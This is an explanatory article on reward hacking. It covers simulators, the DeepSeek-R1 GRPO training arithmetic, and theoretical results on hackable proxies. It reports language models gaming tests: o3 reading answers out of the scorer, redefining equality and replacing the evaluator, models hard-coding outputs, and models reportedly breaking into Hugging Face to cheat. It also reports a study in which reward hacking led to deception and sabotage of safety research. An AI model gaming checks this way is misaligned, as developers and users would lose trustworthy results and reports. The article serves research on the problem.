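In a simplified version of an example from their proofs, one policy has a 1% chance of leaving a safe situation at each step, another has a 2% chance, and neither can return. The policies' action probabilities differ by only one percentage point, but after 100 steps the first policy is still safe in 37% of attempts and the second in only 13%. A detector could find this difference by comparing the policies' occupancy measures, which are how often each policy visits each situation and takes each action there.

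### Who decides which reward is the true one?

Pan and colleagues built the proxy rewards to be faulty, so the five failures out of nine do not show how often a carefully written reward fails. They also chose the true rewards, and in the epidemic and insulin cases a different choice would have turned a failure into a success.

Later researchers chose different true rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues reversed the insulin case, making health risk the true reward and putting the cost of treatment in the proxy. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) did the same in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. Patients would probably find this version more natural, but the agent still over-optimises the proxy, saving money at the expense of the patient's health. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) wrote two different true rewards for each of the traffic,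 epidemic and insulin simulators in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*.

Laidlaw and colleagues trained five agents for each simulator. Each agent started with the weights of a reference policy, which imitated a model of human drivers, a mix of real and hand-written lockdown strategies, or a standard insulin controller. The table gives the median true reward, where numbers closer to zero are better.

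| Simulator | Reference policy | After training on the proxy reward | After training on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin, with health as the true reward | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |

These agents started with acceptable behaviour, and training on the proxy reward made it worse, by a factor of about 25 on the highway merge. Training on the true reward improved on the reference policy in all three simulators, so the learning algorithm was able to do the tasks. The results confirm that faults in the proxy reward can do serious harm, but not that they usually would, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose their training settings mainly to make sure that reward hacking occurred, so that they could test ways of preventing it. The simulators have since become a standard place for such tests, and *Robust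 Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses them.

### Do larger networks always make it worse?

Neither Laidlaw and colleagues nor the 2025 study on repairing rewards compared networks of different sizes in these simulators, so their results don't test the abrupt drops. The networks are also small by current standards. Laidlaw and colleagues' highway-merge network has about 800,000 weights, while large language models have billions.

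Experiments with language models give mixed results, though their rewards are learned from data, not written by hand. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion weights, using a separate learned reward model to provide the true score. The larger model gained less from training but did not over-optimise more. Both models reached their best true score at about the same distance from their starting behaviour, and the gap between their proxy and true scores was almost the same.

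In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights to write stories. The largest model reached the highest peak but began to decline sooner in training. This is closer to the earlier pattern, though they caution that it doesn't prove size was the cause.

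## Programming tasks: language models scored by tests

The language models in those experiments trained on rewards learned from data. Developers also train language models on tasks whose results a program can check, using hand-written scores called verifiable rewards. For a maths problem, the program only has to compare the model's answer with the correct one. For a programming task, it runs the model's code on a set of test inputs and compares each output with the expected one.

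The training loop is the same as for a walking robot. The language model is the policy, the situation is all the text so far, and an action is the next piece of text. In a short puzzle, the model writes one answer and the attempt ends. In a longer task, it works in a copy of a code repository, the files that make up a piece of software. It can edit files and run commands, and the output becomes part of the situation. At the end of either kind of task, the tests determine the reward. The code runs on a real computer, so there is no simulated physics to get wrong. But somebody still has to write the tests, and they cover only some of what the code should do.

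### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this kind of training in detail. Its first model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, began as a general language model and trained without worked solutions from people. Its reward has two equally weighted parts. The accuracy part checks the final answer to a maths problem, or runs the model's code against prepared tests. The format part checks that the model has put its reasoning between two markers, but the content of that reasoning does not affect the reward.

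Each training step uses 32 questions. The model writes 16 answers to each, the reward code scores all 512, and the algorithm, called GRPO, compares each answer with the other answers to the same question:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Here r is the answer's own reward and A is its advantage. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and all 16 have the correct format. The format reward cancels out because every answer gets it. The accuracy rewards average 0.25 with a standard deviation of 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. As in the policy-gradient method, the update makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If only one answer is right, its advantage is 3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing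 from the question.

The update also limits how far the policy moves. For each answer, the algorithm tries to raise

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD

where ρ (rho) is the answer's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. The function "clip" keeps ρ between the two limits, so a right answer brings no further gain once its probability has grown by a factor of 1 + ε. The last term is a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, with D = q − log q − 1, where q is the answer's probability under the reference policy divided by its probability under the new one. If the new policy makes an answer twice as likely, q is 0.5 and D is 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so this costs only 0.0002, a tiny amount next to an advantage of 1.73. It also replaced the reference policy with the latest one every 400 steps.

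Training took 10,400 steps and about 5.3 million answers. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's. Its answers also grew longer, because it learned to check its work and try other approaches, though nobody had rewarded this directly.

DeepSeek chose written rewards for these tasks partly because it had seen models exploit learned ones in large-scale training. It later used learned rewards when training the full DeepSeek-R1 model to be helpful as well, but only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage.

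### Passing the tests without solving the task

Models can exploit tests too. Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the median of a list of numbers. This is the middle number when the list is in order, or the average of the middle two if the length is even. The reward is 1 if the function passes three tests and 0 otherwise. The tests expect 2 for the list [3, 1, 2], 5 for [5] and 2.5 for [4, 1, 3, 2]. This program earns the full reward:

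```
def median(numbers):
    if numbers == [3, 1, 2]:
        return 2
    if numbers == [5]:
        return 5
    if numbers == [4, 1, 3, 2]:
        return 2.5
    return 0
```

For [3, 1, 4] it returns 0, though the median is 3.

| Program | Tests passed | Reward | On other lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts the list and handles both cases | 3 of 3 | 1 | always right |
| Looks up the three expected outputs | 3 of 3 | 1 | nearly always wrong |
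| Sorts the list but forgets even lengths | 2 of 3 | 0 | right whenever the length is odd |

The lookup program scores higher than one that is nearly finished. On a harder task, it might be the only one of 16 attempts to pass. It would then have an advantage of 3.87, and the update would strongly favour programs like it.

A model can hard-code the expected outputs only if it knows them. It often does, because the tests are in the repository or the error messages print the expected outputs. Hidden tests with other inputs would catch a hard-coded program, but not one that interferes with the checking, which is close to reward tampering. In Python, for example, a function can return an object made to count as equal to anything, so it passes every test that compares outputs, including the hidden ones.

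### What METR found in 2025

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes real cases of this kind. METR, which evaluates AI models, had tested OpenAI's o3. Asked to write fast code for a graphics processor, o3 wrote a program that searched the running scorer for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. The program also switched off a function the scorer needed for accurate timing, so it appeared to take almost no time. In another run, o3 redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded. In a third, it replaced the evaluation function with one that always reported a pass.

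METR found reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large set of tasks, though it may have missed some. On RE-Bench, a second set, reward hacking was more than 43 times as common, at about 30% of runs, and on one task o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests the rate is higher because RE-Bench lets the model read the whole scoring function, which makes the function easier to bypass and may also prompt the model to try. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder.

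The agent in CoastRunners could not know that people wanted it to race. METR argues that this explanation doesn't hold for language models, because they can describe what their users want. After o3 had planned one of these exploits, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. But on some other tasks, it consistently said that its exploits were what the user wanted.

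METR also added different instructions to one task and ran each version 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reprints the results.

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the code | 70% |

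With 20 runs each, the difference between 80% and 70% is two runs, so none of the instructions clearly helped. Perhaps o3 took the tasks for a game in which unusual solutions are welcome. The Alzheimer's version counts against this, but METR admits that the story was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real. People paid to do METR's tasks could also have gained by cheating, but METR knows of only one who did so in a similar way.

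### Does the training cause it?

o3 received no reward during METR's tests, so METR thinks it learned to cheat in training, probably on similar tasks. Outsiders can't inspect that training, but they can compare openly available models before and after reinforcement learning. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, did this for four pairs of models, which had all trained on verifiable rewards for maths and programming.

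Their suite has eight settings. In two of them, the model gets three tries at a programming puzzle, but one of the tests requires a wrong output, so no honest solution can pass. The model can use a special command to give up. In another, one of several task files is empty, and the model can either report this or invent an answer. The other five don't involve programming. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota by recording an invalid sale.

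In all four pairs, the model exploited the tasks more often after reinforcement learning, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. The increase averaged 43% in the non-programming settings and 301% in the programming ones. A 301% increase would take a model from exploiting 10% of tasks to about 40%.

Part of this increase may reflect greater ability, since some of the earlier models struggled to get far enough in the harder settings to exploit anything. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell how much the models learned specific exploits in training and how much the training changed their reasoning more generally. The smallest increase, 32%, was in a pair whose earlier model had already learned from the written reasoning of other models trained this way.

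Çağatan and Zhao trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights on the small boards from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. Before training, the models did badly on both the visible reward and the hidden measure. After training on the boat race, the two largest models collected about 22 points of visible reward per attempt by stepping on and off one arrow, but scored near 0 out of a possible 50 on the hidden measure.

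Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration. In their view, the models understand the board well enough to find a nearby reward immediately, so they never discover anything better. The researchers tried to fix this with prompts that encouraged exploration, a longer record of past moves, and an algorithm that assigns credit to individual steps. They tested all three on the board with the absent supervisor, and none worked.

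The rewards are a simpler explanation. Racing earns no more than stepping back and forth, and the agent gains by taking the shortcut whenever the supervisor is away. More exploration would not have changed these rewards.

An untrained version of Qwen3 with 235 billion weights improved from −9 to 22 on the hidden measure when the prompt told it that the aim was to complete laps. A version that reasons at length before acting scored 48 without being told the aim.

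### When the behaviour is hard to produce

*Investigating reward hacking*, from the research group EleutherAI, reports the opposite difficulty, getting models to learn exploits. The researchers built about 750 programming problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind had its own faulty checker, and a secure checker tested whether the code worked. They trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion weights and tried many variations of the method. Unless the prompt asked for exploits, the models learned to use them very slowly, if at all. In one run, the gap between the two checkers' scores grew one-fifth as fast as the reward, and part of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the faulty checkers missed.

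The researchers then trained models on examples of 13 kinds of exploit and tested them on the other 13. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 with 32 billion weights and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 billion both found about 35% of them. Without such a prompt, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems, while Qwen exploited fewer than 5%.

The GRPO formula may explain why reinforcement learning can be so slow here. If a model writes an exploit in one answer out of 1,000, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain one, and the update can't reinforce an exploit that the model hasn't sampled. If honest answers often pass too, an exploit gains no advantage over them. With 12 passes out of 16, for example, every passing answer has the same advantage of 0.58. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* describes experiments that fit this account. The researchers hid rewards for certain keywords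 in instruction-following tasks, and training slowly amplified even patterns that were almost absent at first.

EleutherAI's result is therefore consistent with the others. It shows that a faulty test may do little damage in a short training run if the model rarely tries the exploit, but a larger run gives it many more chances to find the exploit.

### Effects on other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it exploits tests. Golechha, Black and Bloom write in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that the study used programming tasks from the training of Anthropic's own commercial models, and that models that discovered exploits in these tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations. According to Rogero, they became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Further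 training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks.

This makes faulty tests a more serious problem than the loop in CoastRunners, because a language model uses the same network for programming and for everything else, including how it treats people. The CoastRunners agent learned nothing about treating people. Golechha and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tried to reproduce the effect outside a company's production training and succeeded only in part, so it probably depends on details of the training.

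### Rates in 2026

Newer models still exploit tests, at rates that vary widely between evaluations. When a programming problem is impossible, a model can pass its tests only by exploiting them. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives rates for that model and for Claude Opus 4.6. Rogero reports METR's figure for MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks. The last two rows come from *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a tentative study that uses an unfinished benchmark of tasks that tempt models to cheat.

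| Model | Test | Rate | Rate when told not to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | early version of MirrorCode | about 80% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | impossible programming problems | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | impossible programming problems | 37.5% | 20% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | peralice's benchmark | about 30% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | peralice's benchmark | about 10% | – |

Models can also look up the answer. Rogero cites a check in which Cursor, a programming-tools company, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at the software tasks in SWE-bench Pro. An AI auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the tests they were taking.

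Studies have reached different results on whether stronger models exploit tests more. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Stronger models also generally exploited tests more on a benchmark of impossible tasks, except for Claude models. On a benchmark of long programming projects, more capable models exploited tests less.

The low figure for Fable 5.2 may also be misleading. On one of the tempting tasks, it cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence reduced its predecessor's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed task from an ordinary programming benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns more generally that observing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't show that a model is reliable in other settings.

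### Tests that reject correct solutions

A test can also fail code that does what the task asked. Suppose a fourth test for the median function gives it an empty list and requires the error message "no data". If the task didn't specify this message, a correct function that reports "empty list" fails and scores 0.

OpenAI audited part of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark of real software problems, and concluded in February 2026 that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions. Epoch AI, a research organisation, reported this finding in September 2026.

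If one answer in the group happens to pass such a test during training, the correct answers that fail it get negative advantages, and the update makes them less probable. The answer that passes may well be a lookup program. The puzzles with one wrong test in Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' suite create this situation on purpose, but it can easily arise by accident. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* argues that even a careful developer can build a task that a model can pass only by reward hacking. Its example is FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems that expert mathematicians had reviewed for errors and ambiguities.

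### Proof checkers

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs, and a small program at its core checks every step. Because tests cover only a few inputs, a function that looks up three stored answers can pass tests on those three inputs. But Lean would not accept a proof that this function returns the median of every list, because the proof would have to cover lists whose answers aren't stored.

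AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, is rewarded when Lean accepts its proof. It learns much as AlphaZero does, with proof steps instead of game moves. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours.

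A model can't get Lean to accept a false step by making it sound convincing. The scoring program must still reject proofs that add their own assumptions or use "sorry", a keyword that lets people leave a gap to fill in later. Lean's core could in principle contain a bug, but it is small and many people have examined it. Barring such a bug, a proof that passes these checks establishes the statement exactly as written.

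The statement itself can still be wrong. Suppose someone wants a proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers, and writes:

for every n there is a p such that, if p is prime, then p > n

Choosing p = 4 proves this immediately, even though the statement looks reasonable. Since 4 is not prime, the condition is false, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The correct version requires p to be prime *and* greater than n. Lean accepts the proof of the first version because it is valid, but it doesn't show anything about how many primes there are.

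People translated the Olympiad problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof needed far more problems for training than people could translate, so a language model translated those. AlphaProof could learn from proving or disproving even a mistranslated problem, because it still has a definite answer in Lean. In the competition, however, a mistranslation could have led AlphaProof to solve the wrong problem.

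Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, so mathematicians can easily check that the formal version matches. Stating everything that a piece of software should do is harder. A designer might ask for a sorting function and a proof that its output is always in increasing order. A function that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the proof checker Lean will accept the proof. The statement must also require that the output contains the same items as the input.

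## What the cases share: when a higher score stops meaning better behaviour

In all eight cases, people wrote a score and an agent learned to raise it. The cases differed a good deal in what went wrong and where. If a case involved several agents, the table describes one of them.

| Case | What was scored | What was wanted | What the agent did | Where the fault lay | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
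| Go (KataGo) | wins against itself | beating anyone | lost to a ring attack that amateurs can copy | the games it practised on | researchers who trained an opponent to beat it |
| CoastRunners | targets hit | finishing the race | circled in a lagoon | points borrowed from the game | researchers watching the boat |
| Bicycle | getting closer to the goal | reaching the goal | rode in circles | a bonus it never had to give back | its designers |
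| Gran Turismo | progress and passing, minus penalties | fast, fair racing | pushed rivals aside | rules for assigning blame | test drivers |
| Hide-and-seek | seeing the hiders, or staying hidden | using objects as tools | surfed on boxes | simulated physics | its designers, after 380 million games |
| Drone racing (Swift) | quick progress through the gates | beating the other pilot | won 15 of 25 races but took needless risks | a reward that left out the opponent | its designers, from the races |
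| Highway merge | average speed | short commutes | blocked the ramp | the wrong measure of congestion | researchers with a hidden true reward |
| Programming | tests passed | working code | tampered with the scorer | tests the model could reach | outside evaluators |

Where a score came from mattered more than how complex it was. Go's score comes from the rules that define winning, so the remaining weakness was in the practice games. The CoastRunners score was just as simple, but it came from a game whose points did not measure how well a player raced. In Gran Turismo, any of the hand-tuned weights could be wrong, but the designers kept testing the agent with people who knew good driving. Software tests check behaviour exactly, but only on the inputs they cover.

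People found each of these problems by watching the agent, racing it, attacking it or measuring something else, rather than by looking at the training score. It would be better to know before training that a score is safe, and several researchers have tried to work out when that is possible.

### A proxy that can never mislead

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy reward and a true reward hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such switch exists, the rewards are unhackable. Raising the proxy return may then leave the true return unchanged, but it can never lower it.

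Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each room equally, so the true reward is 1 per clean room. One proxy reward counts only the attic and bedroom, and another counts only the attic.

| Rooms cleaned | True reward | Proxy: attic and bedroom | Proxy: attic only |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
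| kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| attic and bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| attic and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| all three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The attic-only proxy is hackable because a robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning the attic raises its proxy reward from 0 to 1 while its true reward falls from 2 to 1. The two-room proxy is unhackable because the two rewards don't move in opposite directions between any pair of rows. It leaves out the kitchen, but one omitted room can never outweigh a room that the proxy counts.

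Ignoring differences in value can also be safe or unsafe. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each is unhackable. Few people would spot by eye that the same proxy becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3. The attic and bedroom together then earn 2 proxy points against the kitchen's 1, but their true value is only 2.5 against the kitchen's 3.

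### Why almost every proxy fails

The table lists eight fixed policies, but a neural network usually outputs probabilities, and that is enough to make the two-room proxy unreliable. Suppose one policy cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen, while another always cleans the attic and nothing else. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy return from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the true return from 1.9 to 1.

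Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in every environment with finitely many situations and actions. If the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if they are equivalent (they rank all policies in the same order) or one of them is trivial (it gives every policy the same return). Potential-based shaping produces an equivalent reward because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount, but hardly any other change that a designer would call a simplification produces one.

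The reason is that a policy's expected return is linear in its occupancy measure:

return = sum over all s and a of R(s, a) × η(s, a)

Here η(s, a) is how often the policy takes action a in situation s, with later visits discounted, and R(s, a) is the reward for doing so. Each policy is a point in a space with one axis for each pair of situation and action, and each reward function is an arrow pointing in the direction that increases its return fastest.

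Let P and T be the vectors for the proxy and true rewards, after removing any part that no policy can affect and scaling both to length 1. Let c be the cosine of the angle between them. Moving the policy's point by ε(P − T), for a small positive ε, changes the proxy return by εP · (P − T) = ε(1 − c) and the true return by εT · (P − T) = −ε(1 − c). Unless c is 1, the proxy return rises and the true return falls by the same amount, so the rewards are hackable. If c is 1, the vectors are identical and the rewards are equivalent.

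The argument requires only that a policy in the set can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set. Skalse and colleagues therefore get the same result for smaller sets of policies, including the set of all policies that come close to the highest proxy return, so considering only well-trained agents does not avoid it.

With a finite list of policies there may be no room for such a step, and then there is a non-trivial unhackable proxy that is not equivalent to the true reward. One can be found by gradually turning the true reward's arrow until two policies that it ranked differently first tie. Turning it further would reverse their ranking, but a tie does not make the proxy hackable. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem omitted, that the policies' points must not all lie on one line. If they did, a return could only rise,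 fall or stay level along that line, so two non-trivial rewards would rank the policies either identically or in opposite orders.

This offers little reassurance, because a safe proxy can exist without being the one the designer chose. The attic-only reward was unsafe even with only eight policies.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also extends the theory from faulty rewards to faulty simulators. It calls a simulator exploitable if some policy does better than another in simulation but worse in reality. Exploitability is again essentially unavoidable on large sets of policies, unless the simulator ranks all policies correctly or all policies get the same return in either simulation or reality. The simulator result is harder to prove because returns are not linear in the probabilities that govern what happens next. It is also more pessimistic, because having a finite set of policies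 no longer guarantees that a safe, imperfect simulator exists.

### Why the true reward often rises first

A score is hackable if a harmful change exists, even if training never makes that change. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study the path that training takes. The puzzle is why a measure works at all before it fails.

An imaginary robot always spends half its time in a kitchen and half in a bedroom. Let x be the share of its kitchen time spent scrubbing, and y the share of its bedroom time spent vacuuming. The proxy reward is 3x + y, but the owner sleeps during the day, so the true reward is 3x − y. Since x and y can each take any value from 0 to 1, the possible policies form a square.

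Training starts in the middle of the square and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which is three units of x for every unit of y.

| Stage of training | x | y | Proxy, 3x + y | True reward, 3x − y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| No more time left to scrub | 1 | 0.67 | 3.67 | 2.33 |
| End | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

At first the robot scrubs much more and vacuums a little more, and the owner is better off. Once x reaches its limit, the robot can raise the proxy only by vacuuming more, which lowers the true reward. The reward function stays the same throughout, but the robot has run out of changes that raise both rewards.

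The same happens with more dimensions. If the two arrows are less than 90 degrees apart and training starts away from the edges, the first stretch always raises the true reward. Each time the path meets an edge it has to turn, and after each turn the proxy rises more slowly for the same amount of change in behaviour. The less a change raises the proxy, the more easily it can lower the true reward. This makes harm more likely late in training and when the arrows are further apart. The harm can also look sudden, as in the traffic simulator, if slightly more optimisation sends the policy to a different corner.

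Karwowski and colleagues assume that ordinary training roughly follows the steepest path. They measured how often the true reward peaks and then falls in small environments they could solve exactly, such as grids of up to 14 × 14 cells. They drew pairs of reward functions at random and blended them to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The true reward fell after a peak in 19.3% of experiments. Agents that discounted the future more heavily were less affected. Designers don't choose rewards at random, so this figure is weak evidence of how often a carefully designed reward would fail.

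### Stopping before the turn

If the designer can put an upper limit θ on the angle between the two arrows, there is a rule for when to stop. Training should stop before the first step for which

gain in proxy return / distance moved < sin θ × length of the proxy's arrow

The distance is measured between occupancy measures. Below this threshold, at least one reward function within the permitted angle would get worse.

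In the robot example, the arrows (3, 1) and (3, −1) are 36.9 degrees apart, and the sine of that angle is 0.6. The proxy's arrow is √10 ≈ 3.16 long, so the threshold is 1.90. On the first stretch the proxy gains 3.16 per unit of distance, so training continues. Along the edge it gains only 1, so training stops at the peak, with a true reward of 2.33.

Now suppose the owner doesn't mind the noise and values vacuuming at half a point, so the true reward is 3x + 0.5y. A designer who still allows for an angle of 36.9 degrees stops at a true reward of 3.33 and misses the 3.5 available at the corner. To continue, the designer would have to be sure that the angle is no more than 18.4 degrees, the angle at which the owner might be indifferent to vacuuming.

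In the experiments, this cautious rule prevented every fall in true reward, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the size and type of environment. If θ is too small, the guarantee no longer holds. A designer of a large system would also have to estimate occupancy measures from many attempts, which is slow and noisy. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. It would have been of little use for CoastRunners, because a designer who knew how far the game's points were from measuring racing would not have used them as the score.

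### What the score leaves out

The robot's proxy gave the wrong sign to something it measured. More often, a designer leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, all of which people want more of, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another.

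They illustrate this with a system that recommends content. People care about the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being, but the objective contains only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and none can fall below 0. (These starting values and limits are invented.)

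| | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Objective | Total value to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At the start, the system puts too few resources into revenue, so shifting some towards it helps everyone. Past the midpoint, each further gain in revenue does more harm than good, and the final result is worse than the starting point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation converges, it always drives every omitted attribute to its minimum. Diversity falls because the resources that support it could go towards the objective instead.

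They also prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large, whichever attributes the designer picks, under two conditions. An omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce the second condition.

The important assumption is that the attributes compete. They did not compete in the Riverraid experiment, where planes that survived longer also earned more of the points that the proxy left out. Swift's reward omitted the opponent, but winning depends mostly on flying fast. An omission is dangerous when the agent can gain points by sacrificing what was omitted, as the agent on the highway merge did with one driver's time.

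### How much would a designer have to specify?

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much information a safe objective must contain. They consider a reward that depends only on outcomes and is fixed before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then finds the best possible policy for that reward.

They define catastrophe by comparison with an untrained agent. A humanoid robot with a random network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot maximising a random reward might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Catastrophe means doing worse than a threshold V somewhere between these two. Under their assumptions, avoiding it requires at least

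bits of information = (1/p) × [V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b))]

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. The value b is what optimising an unrelated reward would achieve, plus a margin for its variability.

With V = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the term in square brackets is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the designer must supply at least 2.3 million bits, because a plan has to cover many outcomes before it includes one that turns out to be attainable. That is about 0.3 megabytes, less than a typical photograph. The bound becomes impractical to meet only with more extreme values. Marklund and colleagues argue for such values because they define an outcome as the entire record of what the agent will observe. Describing one outcome might take terabytes, and a plan might need millions or billions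 of outcomes.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about any other. But a real instruction such as "Do not crash" rules out many outcomes at once. In an extension, the designer can judge outcomes in groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Their conclusion depends on that claim. If a group held a million outcomes whose attainability was independent, at least one would be attainable 63% of the time, and the bound in the example would drop from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits.

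The result is therefore best read as an argument about an extremely capable agent with a fixed goal that generalises poorly. It doesn't apply to GT Sophy, whose designers kept changing the reward. Marklund and colleagues note that most known reward hacking is benign and that designers can usually patch it. They also prove that even a proxy containing very little information can make an agent better than an untrained one if something limits how hard the agent optimises the proxy.

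### Is there a true reward to compare with?

All of these results compare the proxy with a true reward, which somebody has to supply. The judgement of the epidemic agents depended on whether the true reward included political cost, and in Gran Turismo nobody could write sportsmanship down as a reward.

The theorems' conditions are harder to meet when there is no single true reward. If two people rank policies differently, and both rankings come from non-trivial rewards, no non-trivial proxy can be unhackable for both when all policies are available. The early-stopping rule is better suited to this case because it needs only a range of possible true rewards, but a wider range makes it stop sooner.

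More fundamentally, a number may be unable to represent what people want. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function excludes values that people cannot compare or measure on a common scale. Someone may think that neither justice nor mercy is better without thinking that they are equally good. Under a reward function, either one scores higher or both score the same.

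### Can every goal be written as a reward?

Many researchers work from the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004. It holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward. In 2021 Silver and colleagues proposed a related, more ambitious hypothesis, that intelligence can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines rewards that depend only on the current step, not on what came before. It considers three ways to define a task: as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of whole attempts. For each, it proves that there are tasks that no such reward can express.

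*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) gives the example of the task "always go in the same direction". If a reward makes both "always left" and "always right" optimal, then left and right are both optimal actions in every cell. An agent that goes left in one cell and right in the next therefore also acts optimally, so the reward cannot rule it out. The usual fix is to add the first direction to the state, so that the reward can depend on whether the agent repeats it.

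By contrast, when the designer wants one particular policy with a fixed action in each situation, there is always a reward that makes that policy optimal. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) describes one that gives +1 for the action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But designers usually use reinforcement learning because they don't already know what the agent should do, so this reward doesn't help them.

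Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* exactly which preferences a step-by-step reward can express if the discount may vary from step to step. People must be able to compare any two prospects, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. For any prospect ranked between two others, some gamble between those two must be equally good. Mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third must not reverse their order. Finally, adding the same first step to two histories must multiply the difference in their value by a discount that depends only on that step.

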